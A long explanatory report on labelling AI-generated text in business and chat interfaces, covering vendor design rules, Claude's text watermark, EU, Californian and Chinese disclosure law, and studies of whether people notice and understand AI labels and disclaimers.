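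A single scale is easier to display, but it works badly for ordinary cases. If a nurse approves a model's summary without changing a word, "AI-assisted" suggests that the nurse wrote most of it. Cable describes the opposite case in *AI-generated content, trust and authorship*. Cable drafted an article by hand, told ChatGPT to type up photographs of the pages without changing anything, and then decided on its suggested edits one at a time. A model produced the typed text, but the argument and most of the wording were Cable's. "AI was involved" is true of both that article and one that a model wrote from a one-line request.

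The word "reviewed" is also vague. The employee may have corrected the spelling of the storm note without phoning the carrier. A more useful label would read "Written by AI on 3 December. R. Osei confirmed the refund rule on 5 December". Readers could then see that nobody has confirmed the cause of the delay. The software also has to link the approval to the version Osei saw, because a model may rewrite the note the next day.

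SAP's *AI Notice Base Concept*, the business-software company's design rules, bases the duty to check text on how far it travels. If one person uses a low-risk result in one session, that person checks it and the notice can end with the session. If the text passes through several applications, everyone who uses it has to check it, and the notice has to stay with it. This is a sensible precaution against careless approval, but later readers may repeat the first reader's checks unless the system also stores what that reader checked.

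### Notices on copied text

Labels in a database don't help once someone pastes the text into an email. SAP recommends that the copy button add a line to the copied text, such as "Created with AI. Verify before use." The person pasting the text can delete that line, and SAP presents it only as an extra layer of safety. For decisions with serious consequences, SAP also requires hidden metadata that carries the notice between users and applications.

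The added line covers everything in the copied text, so if the customer copies the whole support answer, "Created with AI" applies to the dispatch date as well as the storm. A copy function could instead add the source of each record value, such as "Dispatch date from order 4471, read on 3 December". That would be longer, but the recipient could look up the value.

### What a text watermark can show

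A watermark is harder to delete because it is part of the wording. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with European law. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model normally picks at random when several words would fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey". With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the pick. Readers don't notice the watermark, but a detector with the key can calculate how well the text fits the pattern.

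The mark survives copying and some editing. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists many older models as covered, though the mark is unreliable for some of them under certain settings.

The detector needs many such word choices, and a single claim contains very few. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) gives the example of a 55-word paragraph in which 8 words could be swapped for a similar one. Seven of them match the key in the watermarked version, and four match by chance in the ordinary version. If each word in ordinary text has an even chance of matching, an ordinary paragraph will have seven or eight matches about 3.5 percent of the time (9 of 256 possible outcomes). The example is simplified and Anthropic has not published its settings, but it shows why length matters. "Order 4471 left the warehouse on 2 December" has perhaps one swappable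 word, which would match by chance half the time.

Only one date is correct in that sentence. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't act where only one word is right, so the detector can't distinguish a date that Claude retyped from one that software inserted. The watermark therefore can't separate record values from model text, which is the distinction a mixed interface needs. It also can't separate text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it doesn't show whether a claim is true.

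A missing watermark is weak evidence that text didn't come from a language model, because the text may be too short or come from another company's model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio. Most readers can't check for Anthropic's watermark themselves, since the company offers text detection only to selected organisations such as regulators, news media and researchers.

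### Passing data between agents

Labels are also easy to lose when one agent hands work to another. Agents often fetch data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools, and may exchange messages through a similar format called Agent2Agent (A2A). Both can carry structured data as well as prose, so a tool can return the dispatch date with its origin attached:

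```json
{
  "value": "2026-12-02",
  "source": "orders/4471/dispatched",
  "read_at": "2026-12-03T09:15:00Z"
}
```

The labels are usually lost in the next step, when the first agent's model reads this result and writes to a second agent, "The order left on 2 December and the storm delayed it." The copied date and the inferred cause are now in one sentence with no labels. If the second agent's software treats incoming messages as data, both will look like facts from a tool. Telling the first model to include the source doesn't solve this, because a model can invent a `source` field too.

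The applications have to do the labelling, as they do on a single screen. The first agent's application sends the original tool result alongside the model's message, and the second application looks up `orders/4471/dispatched` again before it shows the date as a record value. Anything that appears only in the message is still labelled as model text. This works only if the second application can access the order system, which may not be the case for an outside company's agent.

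The health standard doesn't yet cover such chains. The earlier HL7 draft listed MCP and A2A steps among the things a Provenance record might capture, but it called these workflows complex and suggested attaching a process diagram. At the August meeting that Health Samurai reported on, participants discussed an AI phone call that fills in a patient questionnaire. Gino Canessa, an engineer at Microsoft, pointed out that this process would need separate Provenance records for transcribing the call, extracting the answers and filling in the form. Moehrke agreed to add a note that this version of the standard leaves chains out.

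Sussdorff's team already does this in its own chain. It saves the transcript as a separate resource, with a label for dictation and its own Provenance record, before passing it to the language model. If a drug name in the chart is wrong, a doctor can open the transcript and see whether the speech software transcribed it wrongly or the language model changed it.

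## Which visible marks are in use, and which does the law require?

A stored label helps readers only if the interface makes it visible or audible. Several large software companies publish the rules their designers follow, under which designers nearly always mark AI output and leave database values unmarked. Recent laws also focus on AI output, and for a chat or a patient message they usually require only a general notice.

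### How business software marks AI content

ServiceNow sells software for help desks and other office services, and much of it consists of forms. When AI fills in a field, the value gets a highlight and a small icon of two sparkles. ServiceNow's design guidance, *Identifying AI content*, also calls for a note that opens when the user hovers or clicks. The note shows whether the AI predicted, generated or summarised the value, and which information it used, such as the contents of other fields.

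Larger areas get different marks. If AI wrote a whole section, a short line at the top describes what the AI did. If it wrote a whole page, an alert appears at the top and a similar line stays beside the page title. ServiceNow also has a separate disclaimer, "Check AI generated content for accuracy". Designers must show it prominently before they may move it to where users have to click to see it.

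ServiceNow also puts the sparkle icon on buttons that start an AI task, so a sparkle near a field may mean that AI wrote the value or that AI will write one if the user clicks. IBM's published design rules, the Carbon Design System, prevent this ambiguity by forbidding designers to use IBM's AI mark on action buttons such as "regenerate". The mark consists of the letters "AI", which become "KI" in German and "IA" in French.

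Carbon Design System's *AI label*, updated in November 2026, has unusually precise rules for where the label goes. If AI produced a whole table, the label goes in the top right corner. For a single column it goes in the column header, for a row at the far left, and for a single cell just before the text. Clicking the label opens an explanation of what the AI did. Carbon Design System's *Carbon for AI* applies the same kind of labeling to anything from one word to an entire page, and adds a faint glow around the parts of the screen that contain AI content.

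SAP prefers fewer labels and normally allows one notice per screen, next to the lowest heading that covers all the AI results. If AI filled in a few scattered cells, SAP puts the notice beside the table's title, whereas IBM would label the cells. The standard wording is "Created with AI. Verify before use." The user can open a longer explanation in a pop-up, which links to a page about data protection.

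SAP uses a coloured highlight to show which results the notice refers to. How long the highlight lasts depends on how complex the task is and on the stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake could do. For simple, low-stakes tasks, users can switch it on and off. For complex, low-stakes tasks, it appears at first and then fades. For high-stakes tasks, it is on by default, and it stays on permanently if the task is also complex. The notice sits above the content when the stakes are high and below it when they are low, so a reader of low-stakes content may reach the warning last.

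Fading keeps the screen tidy, but users can miss the highlight. An employee who takes a phone call while it is showing may come back to a screen on which AI results and record values look the same. The employee can bring the highlight back, but has little reason to try without knowing it was there.

SAP also has the most useful vocabulary. It tells designers to write "recommended" when AI has selected existing information, "generated" when it has created something new, and "predicted" when it has inferred a value. It also tells them to test whether users can distinguish information the AI created from information that came from elsewhere. This guidance comes close to separating copied content from the rest, but users who see "recommended" can tell why an item is on the screen but not whether its wording matches the record exactly.

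### Citations and newsroom labels

Chat products mostly use *inline citations*, which are source labels inside the answer. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents the user has uploaded and puts small numbers after its claims. Clicking a number shows the passage that is supposed to support the claim. ChatGPT similarly adds links to web pages when it searches the web.

Inline citations are more precise than a notice because a citation can mark a single clause and point the reader to a particular source. But the model still wrote the sentence, so unlike the blue background in deterministic quoting, a link doesn't guarantee that the wording matches the source.

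The BBC works with larger units of text. In 2025 it began a trial of "At a glance" summaries, which AI drafts and journalists check and edit before publication, and it promised to tell readers where it had used AI. Apple's italics also marked AI-written summaries, but no journalist had checked them. Readers who learn from one of these labels how much checking to expect could easily misjudge text that carries the other.

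### How the conventions compare

| | ServiceNow | SAP | IBM Carbon | Inline citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side has the mark | AI output | AI output | AI output | Model text, with a link to a source |
| Smallest unit | Form field | One result, by highlight | One word or table cell | Clause or sentence |
| Origin or caution | Both | Both | Origin, with an explanation on click | Origin of the claim |
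| After a person edits | No stated rule | Can persist while several people edit | A "revert" button replaces the label | Depends on where the user edits the text |
| Screen reader | No stated rule | Must have access to the label | Label is a button that users can reach by keyboard | Depends on the name of the link |

IBM's editing rule suits short values. If AI sets a ticket's priority to "high" and an employee changes it to "low", the employee has made the decision, so removing the AI label is reasonable. The revert button brings back the AI's suggestion and its label.

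The rule works less well for longer text. Suppose a text field contains the storm note from the previous section, "Delayed by storm. Refund possible after ten days." If an employee changes "ten" to "10", the label disappears even though the model wrote everything else. Another employee who doesn't know what the revert icon means would think a colleague wrote the note.

Screen readers, which read the display aloud for blind users, can't convey a glow or a coloured background unless text accompanies it. SAP therefore requires text that a screen reader can read, including labels that sighted users don't see. In forms, according to an earlier version of IBM's Carbon Design System rules, the Tab key takes the user to the field first and then to the AI label. A blind user therefore hears the value before learning that AI supplied it, while a sighted user can see both at once.

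The effect of a missing mark also depends on whether the system marks model text or database text. In ServiceNow's, SAP's and IBM's systems, plain text implies that no AI was involved, so model text that loses its mark looks like a record value. If a quotation loses its blue background, it looks like model text, and a careful reader may spend a minute checking something that was already right. A missing AI label is more dangerous because it gives the reader no reason to check.

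### Two conventions on the order screen

The parcel chat shows what these marks leave unclear. Suppose ordinary software writes the whole first line from the order record and calculates the total using a formula the model wrote. The model writes the other two lines. One version of the screen has SAP's notice above all four lines and highlights on the AI results, and the other has inline citations.

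| Line on the screen | SAP's notice and highlights | Inline citations |
|---|---|---|
| "Order 4471 left the warehouse on 2 December" | No highlight | Link to the order record |
| "Your three open orders total $187.40" | Unclear | Links to three order records |
| "The delay is probably due to the storm" | Highlight | Links to the order record and a weather alert |
| "Carriers usually refund after ten days" | Highlight | No link |

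With SAP's marks, a customer who understands the colour can tell the date apart from the remark about the storm. A customer who reads only "Created with AI. Verify before use" will probably think the warning covers the date too. The total is hard to classify because software and the model both contributed to it. The storm and refund lines look identical, although the first draws on two records and the second on none. The customer also can't easily verify the carrier's refund rule, because the screen doesn't show where to check it.

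Inline citations make the refund line stand out because it is the only one without a link. But a missing link could mean that the model relied on general knowledge, that the search for a source failed, or that the designers thought the sentence didn't need one. The other three lines have links, so they look equally well supported, even though one is copied, one derived and one inferred.

### Which laws cover text

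The laws that matter most here are Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, California's AB 3030 on messages to patients, and China's labelling measures. Article 50 imposes three duties that apply to text.

| Rule | Does it cover text? | What must be marked? | Does human review remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Yes, in direct exchanges with AI | Usually one notice | Yes, if a person reviews and sends the text |
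| EU, Article 50(2) | Yes, with an exception for very short text | AI output, by a mark that software can read | No |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Only text that informs the public on matters of public interest | The text, or just the AI part | Yes, if someone also holds editorial responsibility |
| California, AB 3030 | Yes, clinical messages to patients | The message as a whole | Yes, if a licensed or certified provider reviews it |
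| China's measures | Yes | The text as a whole, plus hidden data in files | No |

None of these rules requires a screen to show which values came from a database. Some do distinguish AI output from other content, but often in a form readers can't see.

### The European duties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it expects companies and authorities to apply the article. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

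Article 50(1) requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. Companies can't rely on a sentence in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". The Commission expects repeated reminders where people could more easily be misled, including in health advice, financial advice and complaints handling, which may well include a chat about a late parcel.

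The guidelines come closest to addressing mixed interfaces when they discuss services that blend AI replies with "human-curated content". The company must disclose which specific outputs in these services are AI-generated. This would apply to a chat that alternates between AI replies and help articles written by staff. It is less clear whether it applies to a dispatch date from a database, because nobody curated the date in the usual sense and the guidelines give no similar example.

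The duty ends if the customer's main contact is a person who properly reviews the AI text before sending it. In the write-back example, an employee who checks and sends the model's reply about the storm doesn't have to mention AI. If the employee approves the reply because the storm note looks like a database record, the customer receives an AI's guess from a person, with no visible mark.

An assistant for trained staff also needs no notice under Article 50(1), because the Commission considers it obvious to them that they are using AI. This exception covers many of the screens that ServiceNow, SAP and IBM designed their marks for. SAP cites the AI Act as one reason its guideline is mandatory, but its highlights give staff much more information than this part of the Act requires.

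Article 50(2) requires machine-readable marks on summaries and other text that AI has written or substantially changed. It doesn't cover content that the system only reproduces, or short outputs such as single words and data labels. The duty therefore applies to a model's summary of the order history but not to a dispatch date inserted verbatim. This is close to the distinction between database content and model content, but the law doesn't require the screen to show it.

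In practice, a short chat answer won't have even the hidden mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Under the code, one watermark is enough for ordinary text that isn't in a file, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one. Two hundred tokens is very roughly 150 English words, and the four lines in the parcel chat contain 28.

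Human review doesn't remove the duty under Article 50(2). The exceptions depend on what the AI did and include correcting grammar and translating text. A narrow exception also covers technical output that stays inside a company, but a draft reply to a customer wouldn't qualify because the company intends to send it out.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add these marks. PPC Land (2026) reported that this extension did not apply to the notice telling users they are talking to an AI. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

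Article 50(4) requires a visible label, but for text it applies only to publications that inform the public about matters of public interest. It covers an AI summary of a town council decision on a newspaper's website, but not the parcel chat or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it.

For covered text, the Code allows publishers to label only the part that AI wrote or changed. This is the clearest legal support for marking within a page, although it is optional. The label must include the letters "AI", and the Commission offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified". The Code also requires labels to work with screen readers.

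The Code states that the label is meant to inform people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. SAP's notice covers both, with "Created with AI" for origin and "Verify before use" for caution. A European icon on its own includes no advice about checking.

A publisher can leave the label out if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review has to include fact-checking, not just spelling corrections. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. A newspaper can therefore print an unlabelled summary written entirely by AI once an editor has properly checked it. Under the FHIR guide, by contrast, the AI label stays after a doctor's approval.

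### Messages to patients in California

California's AB 3030 has applied since January 2025. It covers clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their health. Each message needs a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

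The disclaimer applies to the whole message. Suppose a clinic's software sends a patient the potassium result from the previous section together with the model's comment about the new tablets. The patient would see one warning above both, and the law doesn't require any mark to distinguish the measurement from the model's guess.

The message needs no disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The patient would then receive the same number and comment with no sign that AI wrote any of it. This exemption makes sense if the purpose is to warn patients about unchecked text, but it doesn't help a patient who wants to know which parts came from the laboratory.

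### China's labelling measures

China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Article 4 of the measures sets rules for text, although Rijo (2026), in *AI disclosure label*, lists only images, audio and video as the content they cover. The visible label for text can be words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. In a chat, the provider can instead put a prominent notice in the interface or around the text.

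A single notice beside the parcel chat would therefore be enough, and it would cover everything in the chat, including the dispatch date. The measures have no exemption for text that a person has reviewed. Users can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first make clear in its user agreement that the user becomes responsible for labelling it, and must keep records of the request for at least six months.

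## Do people notice the marks and understand them?

A mark helps only if people see it, understand what it means and decide that it matters for their task. People who use the information later must also remember which parts were marked. Some people will fail at each step. If 80% succeeded at each one, only about 41% (0.8⁴) would succeed at all four.

The best evidence on whether people notice and understand the marks comes from news articles, images, search results and security warnings, none of which is quite like an order page or a patient's chart.

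### Do people look at the label?

Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*, asked 40 people on a research campus to read short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. Everyone first read four unlabeled articles. One group then read eight articles with a one-line label at the top, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group read eight with a detailed label of about 60 words that described what the AI had done and how to report errors.

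The researchers told participants to read the label before the article, but six of the 40 said afterwards that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The team left these six out of its analysis because it wanted to study the effect of labels that people had read. For a designer who wants to know whether people see labels at all, the number who missed them is one of the study's most useful results.

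An eye tracker gave usable data for 30 of the others. It recorded *fixations*, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, and the jumps between them. Readers with the one-line label spent about 19 percent more time in fixations and made about 18 percent more jumps than readers with the detailed label. The one-line label was too short to account for the difference, so most of the extra looking was probably at the article. Prajod and colleagues suggest that this label alerted readers to AI without explaining its role, so they searched the text for clues. Several participants did call the label ambiguous. But each of the two groups had roughly 15 people, so a few slow readers in one group could produce a similar gap. Neither pupil size nor the participants' own ratings suggested that any label made reading take more effort.

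In interviews, 22 of the 34 remaining participants preferred the detailed label, although six said people would probably skip it, as they do cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short label that opens into a longer one, which is how IBM's AI label works.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, studied labels on pictures of faces. They first had 169 people rate AI-generated faces online to find ones that reliably looked artificial. Then 30 people in a laboratory each viewed 240 faces, half of them real, for four seconds per face. Each face had either no label or one in the bottom right corner that read "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and the labels were sometimes wrong.

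The team measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Labelled faces tended to produce a slightly larger early response, about a quarter of a second after the face appeared. Wrong labels tended to produce a larger response at a slightly later stage, which researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees. Both results are tentative, because the range of plausible values included no effect. A third measure, linked to emotional engagement, did not change.

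The eye-tracking results were clearer. A label did not change how quickly people first looked at a face. It raised the number of fixations on AI-generated faces by about 4 percent but hardly changed the number on real ones. Each fixation was about 5 percent shorter, so total viewing time stayed much the same. Some of the extra fixations may have been on the label itself, which was inside the area the team counted.

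Both studies made labels easy to notice. The news readers were told to read the label, and the face viewers had to judge after every picture whether AI had helped to make it. An employee looking up a dispatch date has no such reason to look at a label, and the screen may contain dozens of other fields. Designers can therefore infer little about business software from the size of these effects. A doctor reading a chart has more at stake than a news reader but also less time, and neither study shows whether the higher stakes or the shorter time matters more.

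Wrong marks would also be harder to detect on a business screen. Many of the AI faces looked artificial, so a viewer could sense that the label "Made by a human" was wrong. A date that a model has retyped looks the same as one that software inserted, so the reader can tell them apart only by the mark.

### How repeated warnings lose attention

Staff may see the same AI notice many times a day. Research on security warnings suggests that they will soon pay less attention to it, an effect called *habituation*. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them repeated warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, 2015). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling after that.

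*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, explains why people pay less attention to repeated warnings. When a person first sees a warning, the brain forms a model of it and automatically compares later warnings with that model. If they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely at the screen. In the team's five-day scanning study of 15 people, the average number of fixations on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

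The team then tested whether this affects behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card. The students saw fewer than five of these lists per weekday. Among students whose lists always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87 percent to 55 percent. When the design kept changing, it fell only to 76 percent.

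Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, in *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), tested whether people notice when the text inside a familiar message changes. Participants answered the same pop-up box repeatedly, and then the researchers changed one text field. Only a third as many people responded to the change after heavy repetition as after light repetition. Repetition made no difference with two designs that forced people to interact with the field containing the change.

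People are likely to tune out SAP's notice "Created with AI. Verify before use" because its wording is the same above a correct summary and a wrong one. It may be even easier to ignore than a security warning, since nobody has to click it away. People who get used to ignoring one message can also start ignoring others that look like it, so they may ignore an AI notice that resembles a cookie banner without ever having read it.

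Readers are more likely to notice a mark on an individual value than a notice that stays the same on every screen. The blue background behind a quotation moves with the content, so readers learn something new from it on each screen. They also don't have to notice it every time, as long as they know what it means and look for it when a date or dose matters.

The remedies from security research only partly suit these marks. Changing a mark's appearance regularly would stop people from learning what it means. For example, nobody could learn the code if record values were blue on Monday and green on Tuesday. Forced interaction is more practical for a few risky claims. The shop's software could require an employee to click on the refund rule before sending a reply that contains it. If it required a click for every sentence, staff would probably start clicking without reading.

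### Recognising an advertisement among search results

Search engines have long mixed advertisements with ordinary results that look almost the same. Both consist of a title, a short description and a web address, and a small label such as "Ad" marks the advertisement. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, tested whether people can tell them apart. A market research firm surveyed 1,000 people, representative of German internet users, and had them mark the advertisements or the ordinary results on pictures of Google pages.

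Just over 90 percent of the participants rated their ability to search with Google as good or very good, and 81 percent correctly named advertising as a source of Google's income. Yet only a small percentage could reliably distinguish advertisements from ordinary results. *Advertisement identification on search engine result pages* (2019), which also reports on German users, found that 1.3 percent marked every area correctly. The test is strict, because a single mistake counts as failure, but the result leaves little doubt that the labels were not working well.

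In *Google Search Results—They're All the Same, Right?*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) tracked the eyes of 100 people using search pages and then tested their knowledge of Google's advertising. Everyone looked intensely at the advertisements, which were at the top of the page, but people who knew little about Google's advertising were more likely to click on one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a label means little to someone who doesn't know that the page contains two kinds of content.

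The same could happen in the parcel chat. A customer who thinks every line comes from "the shop" has no reason to wonder why one date has a coloured background. Designers can't learn whether customers understand the marks just by asking them, since the German users rated their own understanding so highly. A better test is to give people a picture of the screen and ask them to circle everything that came from the database.

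The comparison with search has limits. The survey dates from 2013, and Google has changed its labels since then. Google also earns money when people click on advertisements, so it has a reason to keep the labels faint, whereas a hospital gains nothing if doctors mistake a model's output for a laboratory result.

People who understand a label may still decide that it doesn't matter. Lewandowski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated advertisements and ordinary results as about equally relevant for shopping searches. Someone who needs a laptop battery can reasonably click on either. Similarly, a customer who only wants to know whether a parcel has left can ignore a mark on the remark about the storm, but not one on the refund rule.

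People find it hard to agree in advance on which content needs a label. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 18 people about AI labels on images. A few participants saw no need to label a harmless picture of a dog or a pie but wanted labels on pictures of politicians. They struggled to define which images needed labels, and most of the 18 ended up wanting them on every AI image.

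### What people infer from a missing mark

Marks also affect how people judge unmarked content. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called one such effect the *implied truth effect*. When some false headlines carry a fact-checker's warning, people find unmarked headlines more believable because they assume those have passed a check.

AI labels differ from fact-checks, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 experiment. They showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, half with AI-generated images and half with real photographs. Each half had six true claims and six false ones. One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For a third group, one in three images was mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one.

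People who saw labels were more likely than those who saw none to believe false claims accompanied by real photographs. They seem to have treated a missing AI label as a sign that the claim was true. They were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images. Labels helped slightly with false claims that had AI images, which people judged correctly 84.9 percent of the time with a label and 82.1 percent without one. Overall, the groups with labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

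Participants relied on the labels but did not seem to trust them fully. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67 percent said they had noticed AI images without a label, and 49 percent said they had noticed real photographs with one, though the question may have encouraged these answers.

The effect may be weaker for text. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's study of AI labels on written headlines found no increase in belief in the unlabelled ones. Another explanation they offer for their own result is that AI labels may distract people from older tricks, such as showing a real photograph out of context.

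On a business form, trusting unmarked content more is often reasonable, because if the software marks every field that AI filled in, the unmarked fields come from people or databases. Incomplete marking can mislead people, however. Suppose the model's storm note was saved in the order record without an AI label, and the screen marks all other AI content. An employee may then trust the note more than if the screen had no marks.

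### Should the mark go on model text, record values or both?

Most companies mark the AI content, which makes sense on forms. If AI filled in two fields out of 40, people would notice two marks, but they would soon stop noticing 38 marks on the record values. In a chat, most of the words come from the model, so that is a reason to mark the few record values instead.

Marking record values is also safer when a mark gets lost, because the worst result is an unnecessary check. But people may read too much into a mark on a record value. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that when Feng and colleagues studied signs showing where images and videos came from, participants confused the credibility of the sign with that of the content. Customers could make the same mistake with a "from our records" badge. Marking record values also doesn't address write-back, so the storm note would still need its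 stored AI label.

If both kinds of content are marked, readers can no longer infer an origin from the lack of a mark, and they can see that a missing mark is a mistake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend looking for ways to certify authentic content as well as labelling AI content. They cite YouTube, which shows "Captured with a camera" when a video's metadata confirms it. Mitrevska and colleagues also argue for labelling human-made images, since viewers may have no other way to identify them. Neither team tested whether labelling both kinds corrects the mistaken beliefs that one-sided labels cause, and twice as many marks could make people stop noticing them sooner.

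For a shop whose customers see only a chat window, marking the record values is probably enough. The case for marking both record values and AI text is stronger where the same people use several kinds of screen. A nurse may spend the morning on forms where plain text means "from the record" and the afternoon with a chat assistant where plain text means "written by AI". Using the same two marks everywhere would remove that contradiction. The marks should differ in shape or position as well as wording, so that people can tell them apart at a glance. Designers would still have to decide how to show a total that software calculated with a model's formula.

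### What people remember a week later

People often need to know where content came from long after they have closed the interface. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 184 people remembered whether they had used AI in their own work. Each participant came up with 40 short ideas for problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence explaining each one. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether the idea and the wording were each theirs alone or produced with AI support.

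| Who produced the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

With two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time. The 37.7 percent therefore means that people usually claimed the AI's idea as their own when they had written the sentence themselves. The study didn't show them the original idea again, so they may have recognised their own wording and assumed the idea was theirs too. They also overestimated their accuracy, by 12 percent for ideas and 6 percent for sentences.

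When a new sentence in the second session dealt with a familiar problem, people said they remembered working on that sentence about 39 percent of the time. The researchers had given these sentences distinctive invented names, such as "AquaClean", which should have made them easier to recognize as new.

The participants were writers who saw no marks in the second session, so the study doesn't show how well a customer would remember a label. They were more like an employee who reads the model's theory about the storm and types it into the order notes in their own words. If the customer complains a week later, that employee may sincerely say that the explanation was their own. Zindulka and colleagues point out that courts may ask lawyers which parts of a document AI wrote, sometimes months after filing. An answer from memory would be unreliable, so the software has to store the origin when someone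 accepts or reuses the model's suggestion.

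## Do disclaimers and AI labels change what people believe and do?

A customer can read and understand the notice "Created with AI. Verify before use" and still believe a false statement about a refund, then wait ten days for money that nobody promised. Researchers have tested the effects of disclaimers and AI labels separately. A *disclaimer* warns that content may be wrong, using the same wording for all content, whereas an AI label identifies only where the content came from. Most experiments on disclaimers measure whether people follow a model's advice, while most experiments on labels measure whether people believe a text.

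### How to measure reliance

If a warning makes people follow less advice of every kind, they will also follow less bad advice, and the warning can seem to work. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use three measures to distinguish this general drop from a drop in following bad advice alone. They count only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, because otherwise the person doesn't have to choose between the two.

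- The rate of following good advice is the share of cases in which people took advice that improved their answer, out of all the cases in which it would have.
- The rate of rejecting bad advice is the share of cases in which people kept their own answer, out of all the cases in which the advice would not have helped.
- The appropriate reliance ratio is the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

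A ratio of 1 means people follow good and bad advice equally often, and a higher ratio means they are better at telling the two apart.

A warning can make people rely on a system less without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Suppose people follow good advice 70 percent of the time and bad advice 50 percent of the time, a ratio of 1.4. If a warning cuts both rates by a fifth, to 56 and 40 percent, the ratio is still 1.4.

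Whether the warning is an improvement depends on how often the system is right. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 customers who at first disagree with a support chat, the chat is right in 950 cases. Without the warning, 665 customers accept a right answer and 25 accept a wrong one. With the warning, 532 accept a right answer and 20 accept a wrong one. The warning prevents 5 mistakes but leads 133 more people to reject a right answer. That could be a good trade if the mistakes are drug overdoses and the 133 people only make an extra phone call, but it is a bad one if the answers are about parcel delivery dates.

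The ratio can also mislead when read alone. People who followed 7 percent of good advice and 5 percent of bad advice would also have a ratio of 1.4, even though they ignored nearly all of the advice.

### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a withheld answer

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through an online research platform. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. After giving each initial answer, they saw advice that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in advance, and then answered again. Right answers earned a small bonus. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time by design.

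One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a fixed disclaimer at the end, which began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw advice that left the answer implicit. On the logic questions it gave reasons for an option without naming it, and on the jar questions it left out the last step of the calculation.

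The results for the logic questions were as follows:

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

With plain advice, people followed 66 percent of the good advice and 56 percent of the bad, so they could barely tell the two apart. Highlighting and the implicit answer made people reject more bad advice. People also followed less good advice, but that drop could have been chance. Only the disclaimer produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of good to bad advice followed. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference this large would arise about 4 percent of the time.

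This is the disclaimer's best result in the experiment, but it is fragile, with only two questions and about 100 people per group. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with the plain version 12 times across both tasks, and one such result in 12 can easily occur by chance. The implicit answer's ratio of 1.54 is also close to the disclaimer's 1.62, so the experiment doesn't show that the disclaimer worked better. No version significantly changed how many logic questions people finally got right. Across all groups, that share rose from 36.0 percent before the advice to 46.1 percent after it. It would have been 62.1 percent if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the advice had it.

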